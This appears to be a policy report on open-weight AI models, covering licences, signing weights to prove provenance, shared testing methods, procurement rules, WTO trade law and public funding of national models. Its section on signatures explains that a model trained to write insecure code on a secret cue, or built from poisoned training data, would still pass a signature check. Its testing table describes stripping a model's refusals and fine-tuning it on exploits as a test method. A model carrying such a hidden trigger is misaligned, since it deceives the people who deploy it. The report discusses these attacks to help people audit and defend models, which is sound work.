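The Linux Foundation offers a single licence, OpenMDW, for everything in a release. *For Approval*, the request for OSI to approve the licence, explains that academic researchers had found it complicated to choose a separate licence for each part of a release. OpenMDW grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, so the user doesn't need to know which of them applies. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 in May and announced that Nvidia would use it for future Nemotron models.

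Fontana sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0, and one clause in OpenMDW may put some users off. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses the right to use the model. For example, a newspaper that thinks a developer trained the model on its articles would lose that right if it sued for copyright infringement.

A standard permissive licence also can't help developers that want to charge large hosts, as Moonshot does. Standard commercial terms would be more useful to them. If Moonshot and MiniMax defined "hosting" and "revenue" the same way, a cloud company's lawyers could review the definitions once and then negotiate only the price.

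### Checking that a file is genuine

A hospital that downloads a model from a mirror site wants to know that nobody has altered it on the way. A digital signature lets the hospital check. With GLM-5.2, it would work like this:

1. Z.ai runs each weight file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. With the common SHA-256 function, the fingerprint can be written in 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
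2. Z.ai puts the fingerprints in a list and signs the list with its private key, a secret number that only Z.ai holds.
3. Z.ai publishes the signed list with the weights. It also publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.
4. The hospital downloads the weights from any site and calculates the fingerprints again. For GLM-5.2's 1.51 terabytes, this takes about 25 minutes at a gigabyte per second.
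5. The hospital checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprints. If everything matches, it has exactly the files that Z.ai signed.

The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, released a tool for signing models in 2025. The hospital needs to get the public key from a source it trusts, because an attacker could publish altered weights with a different key and claim that both came from Z.ai. An attacker who stole Z.ai's private key could also sign altered weights.

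Compression and fine-tuning change a model's files, so Z.ai's signature wouldn't match the version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia compressed. Nvidia would have to sign its own version and state which of Z.ai's files it started from. A series of such statements records a model's provenance, meaning where its weights came from and how they were changed. But a signature only proves who made a statement, so a company could still sign a false account of a model's origin or leave out the original model altogether.

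A valid signature also doesn't show that the model is free of hidden behaviour, because signing only protects buyers from tampering that happens after the developer signs the model. If a developer trained a model to write insecure code on a secret cue, that behaviour would already be in the weights when the developer calculated the fingerprints, so the signature would still match. The same would happen if someone had slipped harmful examples into the training data without the developer noticing.

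US critics of Chinese models worry mostly about the developer. The Office of Senator Cotton warned in July that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that auditing them gives only limited assurance. The warning about audits is fair, but signing at least lets auditors attach their results to a file's fingerprint, so a buyer can confirm that the auditors tested the same file.

### Testing a modified model

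A shared method for testing modified models would have to specify the details that can change the result. The table gives an example for a hacking test, with invented figures.

| What the method specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| The file | The fingerprint of the published weights |
| The modifications | Testers remove the refusals, then fine-tune the model on a set collection of exploits |
| The attacker's budget | $10,000 of computing and two weeks of expert work |
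| Tools and attempts | Web search, and ten attempts at each task |
| The comparison | The best open models of a year earlier, modified in the same way |
| The published result | Scores, margins of error, attacks the testers did not try, and a date for testing again |

The budget for the simulated attack probably matters most. Some safeguards withstand a short attack but not a longer one, so two laboratories with different budgets could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A higher budget simulates a state-backed attacker more realistically, but fewer laboratories could afford to repeat the test.

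A standard should also cover people who make a model less safe by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes could therefore make the model less safe without knowing it. The hospital needs a short test to run before and after fine-tuning, rather than a two-week attack by experts.

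Standards bodies have mostly written about how organisations should manage risk:

- **NIST**, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and BSA describes the framework as a common language for companies in different industries. In 2024 NIST drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models. SIIA, a software trade association, complained that the draft treated all such models alike. NIST has also drafted a cybersecurity profile for AI.
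- **ISO and IEC**, the main international standards bodies, published guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) in 2023. An auditor can certify that a company follows the second one. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, so it doesn't show what any particular model can do.
- **CEN and CENELEC**, the European bodies, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. They started with high-risk systems such as hiring tools, not with general-purpose models, and missed their original deadline of April 2025.
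- **TC260**, a Chinese standards committee, recommends that open-source developers and communities work together on disclosing risks and defining prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues.

None of these documents gives testers a detailed, repeatable procedure for modifying an open model and measuring the result, partly because researchers still disagree about which modifications reveal the worst case. A standards body could start with a method that specifies a few known attacks and add others later. The results would show only how harmful a model can become under those attacks, but that is more than most developers publish.

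### How a voluntary standard gains force

A company can ignore a voluntary standard until someone it depends on asks for it, and governments can ask through procurement. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes US guidance directing all federal agencies to revise their purchasing policies for language models. An AI company that wants federal customers then has to meet the new terms, although Congress passed no law requiring them.

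Private contracts have a similar effect. A bank can require its software supplier to use only signed weights, and the supplier must then require the same of its model provider. An insurer could charge less to cover a company that tests its models, or refuse to pay for damage caused by an untested one. Insurers may be slow to do this, because they need records of past losses to set prices and there are few reliable records of harm from open models.

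EU law can give a standard more force through a presumption of conformity. Once the European Commission accepts a European standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that its method is good enough. Most companies follow the standard because it is easier, so the people who write it have a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models, whose developers can rely on the EU's voluntary code of practice for now.

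### What the software industry asked for

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, wants the US government to use guidance and purchasing to support open models. Its 44 members include Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM, SAP, Salesforce and Zoom. Most mainly sell business software, so they gain from cheap models they can build into their products.

In August, BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* called for practical government guidance on how to evaluate where an open model came from and verify that nobody has altered it. BSA also asked for neutral procurement, in which agencies judge a system by its performance, security and fitness for purpose. In December, it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

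The request for neutrality is partly a response to a contract clause proposed in June by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies. The clause would allow foreign open-source components only if they meet conditions on control by foreign governments. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) argues that suppliers often couldn't tell whether they complied, because developers routinely fine-tune, distil and rename models, and the documentation often doesn't name the original model. The clause also doesn't define when a model stops counting as foreign. BSA wants GSA to allow foreign open-weight models as long as the system that uses them meets existing rules on security and data protection.

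In July, BSA told GSA that tracing a model's ancestry is often impossible, yet a month later it asked the government to explain how to evaluate provenance. The two positions are compatible if the guidance helps developers keep better records of new models. But better records would also make it easier to enforce the kind of origin rule that BSA opposes.

GSA's AI clause could exclude American open models too. It would make contractors pass some of its requirements on to the model's developer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's objection that the publisher of an open model may have no relationship with the government and never handle government data. Such a publisher couldn't meet the requirements, so agencies couldn't buy products that contain its model. Palantir objected that a company offering other developers' models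 can't take responsibility for how those models work.

Nvidia's and Palantir's objections both have merit, but if GSA accepted both in full, nobody would be responsible. A better rule would divide duties by what each company controls. The developer can sign and document its weights when it publishes them. The contractor chooses the model, configures it and handles the government's data, so it should check the signature and test the finished system.

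### Cost, exclusion and delay

Large companies can afford tests that smaller organizations can't. If certification cost $500,000 (an invented figure), Amazon could easily pay it, but a university might decide not to publish its model. Open weights make it easier to share the cost, because every buyer can use the same file. If 1,000 hospitals split the cost, each would pay $500, and a digital signature on the file would let each one check that its copy is the one that passed. Cost-sharing doesn't work for thousands of fine-tuned versions with a few users each, so those need a cheaper test.

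Standards can also go out of date before they are finished. An international standard often takes about three years to write. Moonshot publishes a major model about every six months, so it could release six in that time. A standards body can reduce the problem by limiting the standard to procedures, such as how to record a modification or report a margin of error. A testing institute could then update the tasks and pass marks every few months. The institute would need clear rules for those changes, or developers wouldn't know what their next model has to pass.

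A government or a group of companies can write a standard that keeps out a rival without naming it. A rule that only laboratories in one country may certify models would favour that country's developers. A rule that developers must monitor every user would exclude all open-weight models. Disputes over such rules are common in the trade of ordinary goods, and trade law provides a way to handle them.

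### Testing properties or testing origin

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments set technical requirements for legitimate purposes, including national security. The requirements must not restrict trade more than necessary, and they must treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones. For example, a government may reject imported toasters that catch fire only if it also rejects domestic toasters with the same fault.

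A test of properties might reject any model that writes insecure code in more than 5% of test tasks, whether it comes from Moonshot or Amazon, while a test of origin would reject Moonshot's model because the company is Chinese, whatever the model scored. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes US legislation based more on origin, since it would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A version based on properties would run the same tests on both and publish the results.

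A rule can discriminate against foreign products even if its wording is neutral. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove but exempted menthol. The ban didn't name a country, but the clove cigarettes came mostly from Indonesia and the menthol ones mostly from American factories. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the United States had treated the imported cigarettes less favourably than the domestic ones. A model standard could fail for the same reason if it penalised a weakness found mainly in Chinese models but excused an equally serious one in American models.

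A model's origin can still matter for sensitive systems, because testers can't rule out hidden behaviour. For less sensitive ones, such as a city's translation tool, testing the finished system should usually be enough.

Trade law would give Chinese open models little protection in practice. The relevant WTO agreement covers goods, and members haven't settled whether a downloaded file is a good. A government can also invoke a national security exception. Purchasing rules, such as those of the US General Services Administration, fall under a separate agreement on government procurement, which China has not joined.

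## Which partnerships and public funds can sustain open models?

A government that wants open models to stay available can pay researchers to train one, adapt weights a company has published, give developers time on public computers, or buy from a company that publishes its weights. Adapting published weights is the best value for most countries because it costs far less than training and starts from a stronger model, although it relies on someone else to keep publishing. Public research projects in the United States and Switzerland have produced useful and unusually transparent models, but none has come close to matching the best open ones.

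| Support | Example | Budget | Result so far | Who decides on the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | OMAI, United States | $152 million over five years | Molmo 2, Olmo Hybrid and other research models | Ai2, the institute that leads it |
| Public research | Apertus, Switzerland | Over 10 million GPU hours, plus university funds | Apertus 1.5 | The Swiss universities |
| Adaptation | SEA-LION, Singapore | S$70 million national programme | Versions built on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus | Singapore, using whatever base models others publish |
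| Adaptation | PLLuM, Poland | 14.5 million zloty (about $3.6 million) | Polish-language models | Poland, with the same limit |
| Shared computing | EU gigafactories | About €30 billion | None, still planned | Whoever gets time on the machines |
| Government as customer | HUMAIN's order from MiniMax | Unknown | humain-m3, an Arabic model | Depends on the contract |

(A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour.)

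### Training a model with public money

The main American example is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), which is developing a set of fully open models for scientists. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. NSF provides its share in instalments and had committed $18.1 million by June 2026, according to its award record, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*. That is about a quarter of its share in the first sixth of a project that runs until July 2030, so OMAI isn't short of money yet, but the rest of NSF's share depends on later decisions.

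Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced in May that the project's Nvidia-based computers were running and listed the first results. Molmo 2 can follow objects through a video, and its 8-billion-weight version beats the original 72-billion-weight Molmo on key tests. Olmo Hybrid matches earlier models with roughly half the training data in some cases. On 30 November, Ai2 added Olmicro, five small models with copies saved throughout training so that researchers can see when a model acquires an ability.

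Companies have little reason to publish material like this, which makes it a good use of public money. But a business that wants a coding agent can't replace Kimi K3.1 Pro with any of these models. The largest version of Ai2's flagship, Olmo 3, has 32 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many. In October Ai2 released training software designed for models with trillions of weights. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as one of the systems behind the next Olmo. Ai2 would still have to pay for the computing. OMAI's budget averages about $30 million a year, while Z.ai spent on research at an annual rate of more than $600 million in the first half of 2026.

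Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, acknowledged the problem when its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in March 2026. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Microsoft then hired Farhadi, two other leading researchers and Ai2's former chief operating officer, GeekWire reports. OMAI continues without them. A grant can buy chips, but it's much harder for a nonprofit to match the pay and computing power that Microsoft offers researchers.

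Switzerland trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. EPFL, one of the two federal universities behind the model, reports in *Apertus* that the investment was more than 10 million GPU hours, plus money from the universities' governing board. The GPU hours would be worth $20 million to $30 million at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 each, but they also covered research on other models.

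Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Alibaba's Qwen had reached three billion downloads by August (The Business Times, 2026, *Alibaba's Qwen hits 3 billion downloads, outpacing China and US AI rivals*). The comparison is unfair because Qwen is a large family of models and has been around longer, but those advantages probably don't account for all of the 750-fold difference. Apertus's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 organisations or products that use the model and more than a hundred derivative models, which are modest numbers for a national flagship.

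Apertus suits some of its uses very well. The canton of Ticino handles official documents in Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages, and about 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, far more than in most models. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes a translation system that keeps these documents under the canton's control. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* describes a Basel newsroom that runs the model locally to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament.

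The model is weaker elsewhere. Some early users called it "unusable". The head of language processing at Artificialy, a Ticino company that likes Apertus and uses it for clients, estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best US models when it came out. The largest version also trailed open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency, tried Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city and decided not to use it for clients, mainly because its answers strayed too far from the sources. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap. (Liip also found that one wrong answer about Zurich's population was partly the fault of its own search software.)

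Apertus is weak partly by choice, because its team uses only public data that it can document and respects website owners who opt out. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national programme that builds SEA-LION, told Ibrahim that being truly open-source rules out some data and that performance suffers. The Apertus team also says openly that it isn't trying to rival frontier models. By that standard Apertus is a moderate success, but it uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and Lavrovsky concedes that people dispute whether it should.

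France had a worse experience than Ticino, which gave its model one job that it could do. In January 2025 a publicly funded consortium led by the software company Linagora opened a chatbot based on its own small model, Lucie, to everyone. Lucie got simple arithmetic wrong and discussed cows' eggs as a food, and Linagora took it offline within days. The researchers said they had released an unfinished academic project. The weights may still have been useful to other researchers, but a government that presents such a model as a national ChatGPT invites people to compare it with ChatGPT.

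### Adapting a model that someone else trained

AI Singapore built its earliest SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion weights, and then turned to adapting larger foreign models for South-East Asian languages. Ho (2026), in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*, describes the latest change as swapping Llama for Qwen. The change is less final than that suggests, because AI Singapore has also built a version on Apertus, which it chose for research that required knowing exactly what data went into the model.

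This matches what Singapore's ministers say they want. On 17 June 2026, five days after the US order that shut down Anthropic's newest models, digital minister Josephine Teo argued that countries should choose AI for what it can do rather than where it comes from (AsiaOne, *Choose value over origin*, 2026). *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) reports that by October the government was focusing on getting businesses to use AI and on secure access to computing.

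Alibaba's decision in November to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max tested the approach. The damage to SEA-LION is probably small for now. AI Singapore built its first Qwen-based SEA-LION on a model with 32 billion weights, and Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. National projects rarely need the flagship, and few could afford to run it.

Ukraine chose Gemma as the base for its national model. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting digital minister, wrote in his foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Ukraine could use the model in its government app, Diia, which has more than 23 million users and already offers an AI assistant on its website. The model was still being fine-tuned in February, so the choice of Gemma shows what Ukraine wanted from a base model but is little evidence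 of how well the finished one works.

Adapting an existing open-weight model can be cheap. Poland's digital ministry paid 14.5 million zloty for PLLuM, which its developers built on Mistral's models and Llama. A project can also change its base model. The institute behind Bulgaria's BgGPT built the first version on Mistral and later ones on Gemma.

Some governments adapt existing models even when they have the money to train their own. The United Arab Emirates' flagship reasoning model of September 2025, K2-Think, is built on Qwen 2.5. Consensus Drift found that governments started about one new Qwen-based project per quarter in 2025, including two in Thailand and one in Uganda. European governments, by contrast, started more of their new projects from scratch that year, including Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM.

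### Sharing computers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give American academics the computing, data and models that usually only companies can afford. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 that relies heavily on contributions from other agencies and companies. The pilot suits university teams that need to run many small experiments, but it wasn't designed to train one large model, and companies can stop donating computing time.

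The EU's plans are much bigger. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that the European Commission plans seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion. They would add to 19 smaller sites called AI Factories. But the EU has only 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% for the United States, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

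More computing in Europe won't by itself produce more open models. The gigafactories will need private investors, who will want customers that pay well, and closed developers may pay more than open ones. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that the AI Factories favour applicants with open-source plans when allocating computing time, and the gigafactories could do the same. If the machines last five years, reserving a twentieth of them for these applicants would be worth about €300 million a year, ten times OMAI's annual budget. A funder could require users to publish their weights in return, since otherwise a company could train a model on public machines and keep it closed.

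### Paying a developer as a customer

Ticino can run Apertus without paying its developers, and any money it spends on installation goes to whoever does the work. To support a developer, a contract has to cover something beyond the current weights, such as maintenance, staff training or a new version every year.

EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. The Centre for Future Generations wants them to spend some of that money with European open-weight developers instead of subsidizing the developers directly. If they spent 0.01% of the total this way, the €200 million would equal roughly a third of what Z.ai spends on research. Reaching that sum would take many contracts, because 27 countries run separate purchasing systems and thousands of offices make their own decisions.

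The form of the contract matters as much as the amount. HUMAIN's order from MiniMax was more like buying a result than subsidising a laboratory. France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026. Such agreements usually set prices and terms without promising how much the buyer will order, so a developer can't easily borrow against one to train its next model. A three-year contract with a minimum payment provides steadier income. In return, the buyer could ask for the weights of each new version and a clause that releases them if the company fails or changes its policy.

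Governments that buy open models may keep paying a national supplier whose model has fallen behind, and staff will then go back to ChatGPT. For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations opposes a general duty to buy open models and would favour them only where they have clear advantages, such as in public services with sensitive data. That position seems right, and yearly tests against rival models would show a ministry when to end a contract.

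### What became of the US AI Action Plan

In America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the government should support them but let developers decide whether to release their models openly. The plan recommended better access to computing for start-ups and academics, a permanent organisation to run the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a new national strategy for AI research, and a Commerce Department effort to get small businesses to use open models. It set no budget or deadline for any of these.

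Ai2 apparently applied for the OMAI award before President Trump took office, since the NSF numbers its proposals by fiscal year and this one starts with 24. The plan can therefore be credited with creating a welcoming climate for OMAI, but not with the idea. OMAI can look like the plan's most concrete result because the award began three weeks after the plan came out, and Wells presents it as aligned with the plan in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*. OpenAI also praised the plan when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, though it must have trained that model before the plan came out.

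In 2025 the NSF asked for proposals to set up an operations centre for NAIRR. That moved the project beyond a pilot, but on a far smaller scale than the task force had wanted. None of the AI orders listed on the White House's *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* page has open models in its title.

In August 2026 the White House published a national security technology strategy that names 15 critical technology areas, including AI and autonomy, which has 12 subfields. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI isn't one of these subfields, and that neither open weights nor open-source software development appears in the 24-page document.

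The omission may not mean much, because open release is a way of distributing a technology and the strategy says its lists aren't comprehensive. Stan adds that the White House science office still had to produce a separate AI plan, which might cover open models. Still, programme managers have one less document to cite when justifying grants for open models. In practice, the administration helped American open developers more by leaving them alone than by funding them. That same month, it reportedly exempted them from its review of frontier models. In a July 2026 open letter, Microsoft and others were still asking for computing power for start-ups and researchers, which the administration's 2025 AI plan had recommended.

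### Is an adapted model independent enough?

Adapting existing open models is enough for most public services, as long as at least two suppliers in different countries keep publishing good ones. If each adaptation cost as much as PLLuM did, a government could adapt one American and one Chinese model every year for about $7 million, less than a quarter of OMAI's annual budget. It would have stronger models than Apertus, and losing one supplier would set its work back by some months.

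The Tony Blair Institute says building national models from scratch is often an inefficient use of resources because they quickly become obsolete. The Apertus results support this. But adapting existing open models is cheap only because Meta, Google and Alibaba pay to train them, and these companies may stop publishing their models.

A few publicly trained models are therefore worth having as insurance, but not every country needs its own. Of the 50 national language-model projects that Consensus Drift counted, 43 have released their weights in some form or promised to, so one country's model can become another's base, as Apertus did for Singapore. Public models also serve users who have to know what is in the training data, a need that Qwen and Gemma can't meet. The Apertus team plans two releases a year, according to an interview published by the Swiss software company ti&m. Keeping to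 that schedule would provide better insurance than building one ambitious model that nobody updates.

### Could several countries fund a model near the frontier?

Ten countries could pay for a leading open model with $60 million each, slightly more than the S$70 million (about $52 million) that Singapore set aside for its whole language-model programme. The final training run is only part of the cost, because researchers first try many things that fail. Ai2 estimates that this exploratory work takes up to 82% of the effort in some cases. At that share, a model with a $100 million final run costs about $560 million in total. Z.ai's yearly research budget suggests a similar figure for a laboratory that publishes one of the best open models.

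The governments would have to pay this amount every year, however, and might need to spend more than Z.ai does. American agencies accuse Z.ai of large-scale distillation from closed models, a shortcut that a group of governments could hardly take. If the group followed Apertus's rules on data, it would need even more money or have to accept a weaker model.

A conditional pledge could stop countries from relying on others to pay. Each of the ten governments would promise $60 million, but none would have to pay unless all ten signed. A government that stayed out would then risk stopping the project rather than benefiting from it for free. Members could also get benefits that outsiders don't, such as priority for their languages, a month of early access and jobs for their researchers. Contributions could instead be based on national income, as they are at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

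The harder problems are staff and speed. CERN's members can debate a new machine for years because the physics they study doesn't change, but an AI model that arrives a year late may be useless. Existing European efforts are also too small. OpenEuroLLM started in 2025 with €37.4 million for about 20 organisations over three years, around 2% of Z.ai's annual rate of spending. Public laboratories can cooperate without a treaty, and the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science* website lists a summit of open-source model builders in September 2026. But sharing methods is much easier than agreeing on a single model, location and leader.

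Countries might do better to pay a company that already trains models. The Centre for Future Generations puts Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems, far closer than Apertus was at launch. It also warns against relying on a single supplier. Governments could avoid that by promising a payment to whichever developer first publishes a model that reaches an agreed standard in their languages. Donors made a similar pledge in 2009 of $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines that met set requirements. The developer would carry the risk of failure, and governments would need to keep the test questions private.

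So a jointly funded model near the open frontier is possible, but probably only if the members let one laboratory or company make the day-to-day decisions. A model near the closed frontier looks unaffordable, because the leading American companies spend many times more than Z.ai.

### Can funders insist on safety testing?

A funder can make a grant conditional on pre-release testing if the money is worth more to the developer than the condition costs it. Suppose a company is offered a hypothetical $20 million grant. Testing and the delay would cost it $3 million, and it sees a 10% chance that the results will block a release worth $50 million, an expected loss of $5 million. The condition therefore costs $8 million, so the company would accept the $20 million grant but turn down a $5 million grant on the same terms. A funder can make a small grant more attractive by paying for the tests and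 agreeing in advance which results would stop a release.

Apertus gives some reason for optimism because its developers accepted strict data limits that made the model worse and still published it. But a company has more alternatives than these developers, which are universities with public funding and no shareholders, and the limits were partly their own idea.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a softer condition for purchasing, under which buyers prefer a product with published safety evaluations over an equally capable one without them. A developer that skips the tests can still bid, so the rule drives nobody away, but it works only when buyers can choose between similar products. The Centre also criticizes the EU for spending heavily on computing and training but comparatively little on coping with misuse. A funder could start by reserving perhaps 5% of every model grant for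 outside testers. On OMAI's budget that would be $7.6 million, which would pay for a lot of screening.

Conditions on funding, though, mostly affect developers that need public money, such as Ai2 and the Swiss universities, whose models are unlikely to add much danger. Moonshot and Amazon make far more capable models without that money, and a company that expects to fail a required test has the most reason to refuse the grant. Pressure from a developer's own government seems to have a wider effect. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026) reports that these companies acted after a series of official signals about AI risks. Moonshot limited its model's hacking ability and still published the weights, while Alibaba kept its flagship closed, perhaps for commercial reasons. A funder that cares about availability as well as safety would have to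 make releasing a limited model more profitable than keeping a model closed.
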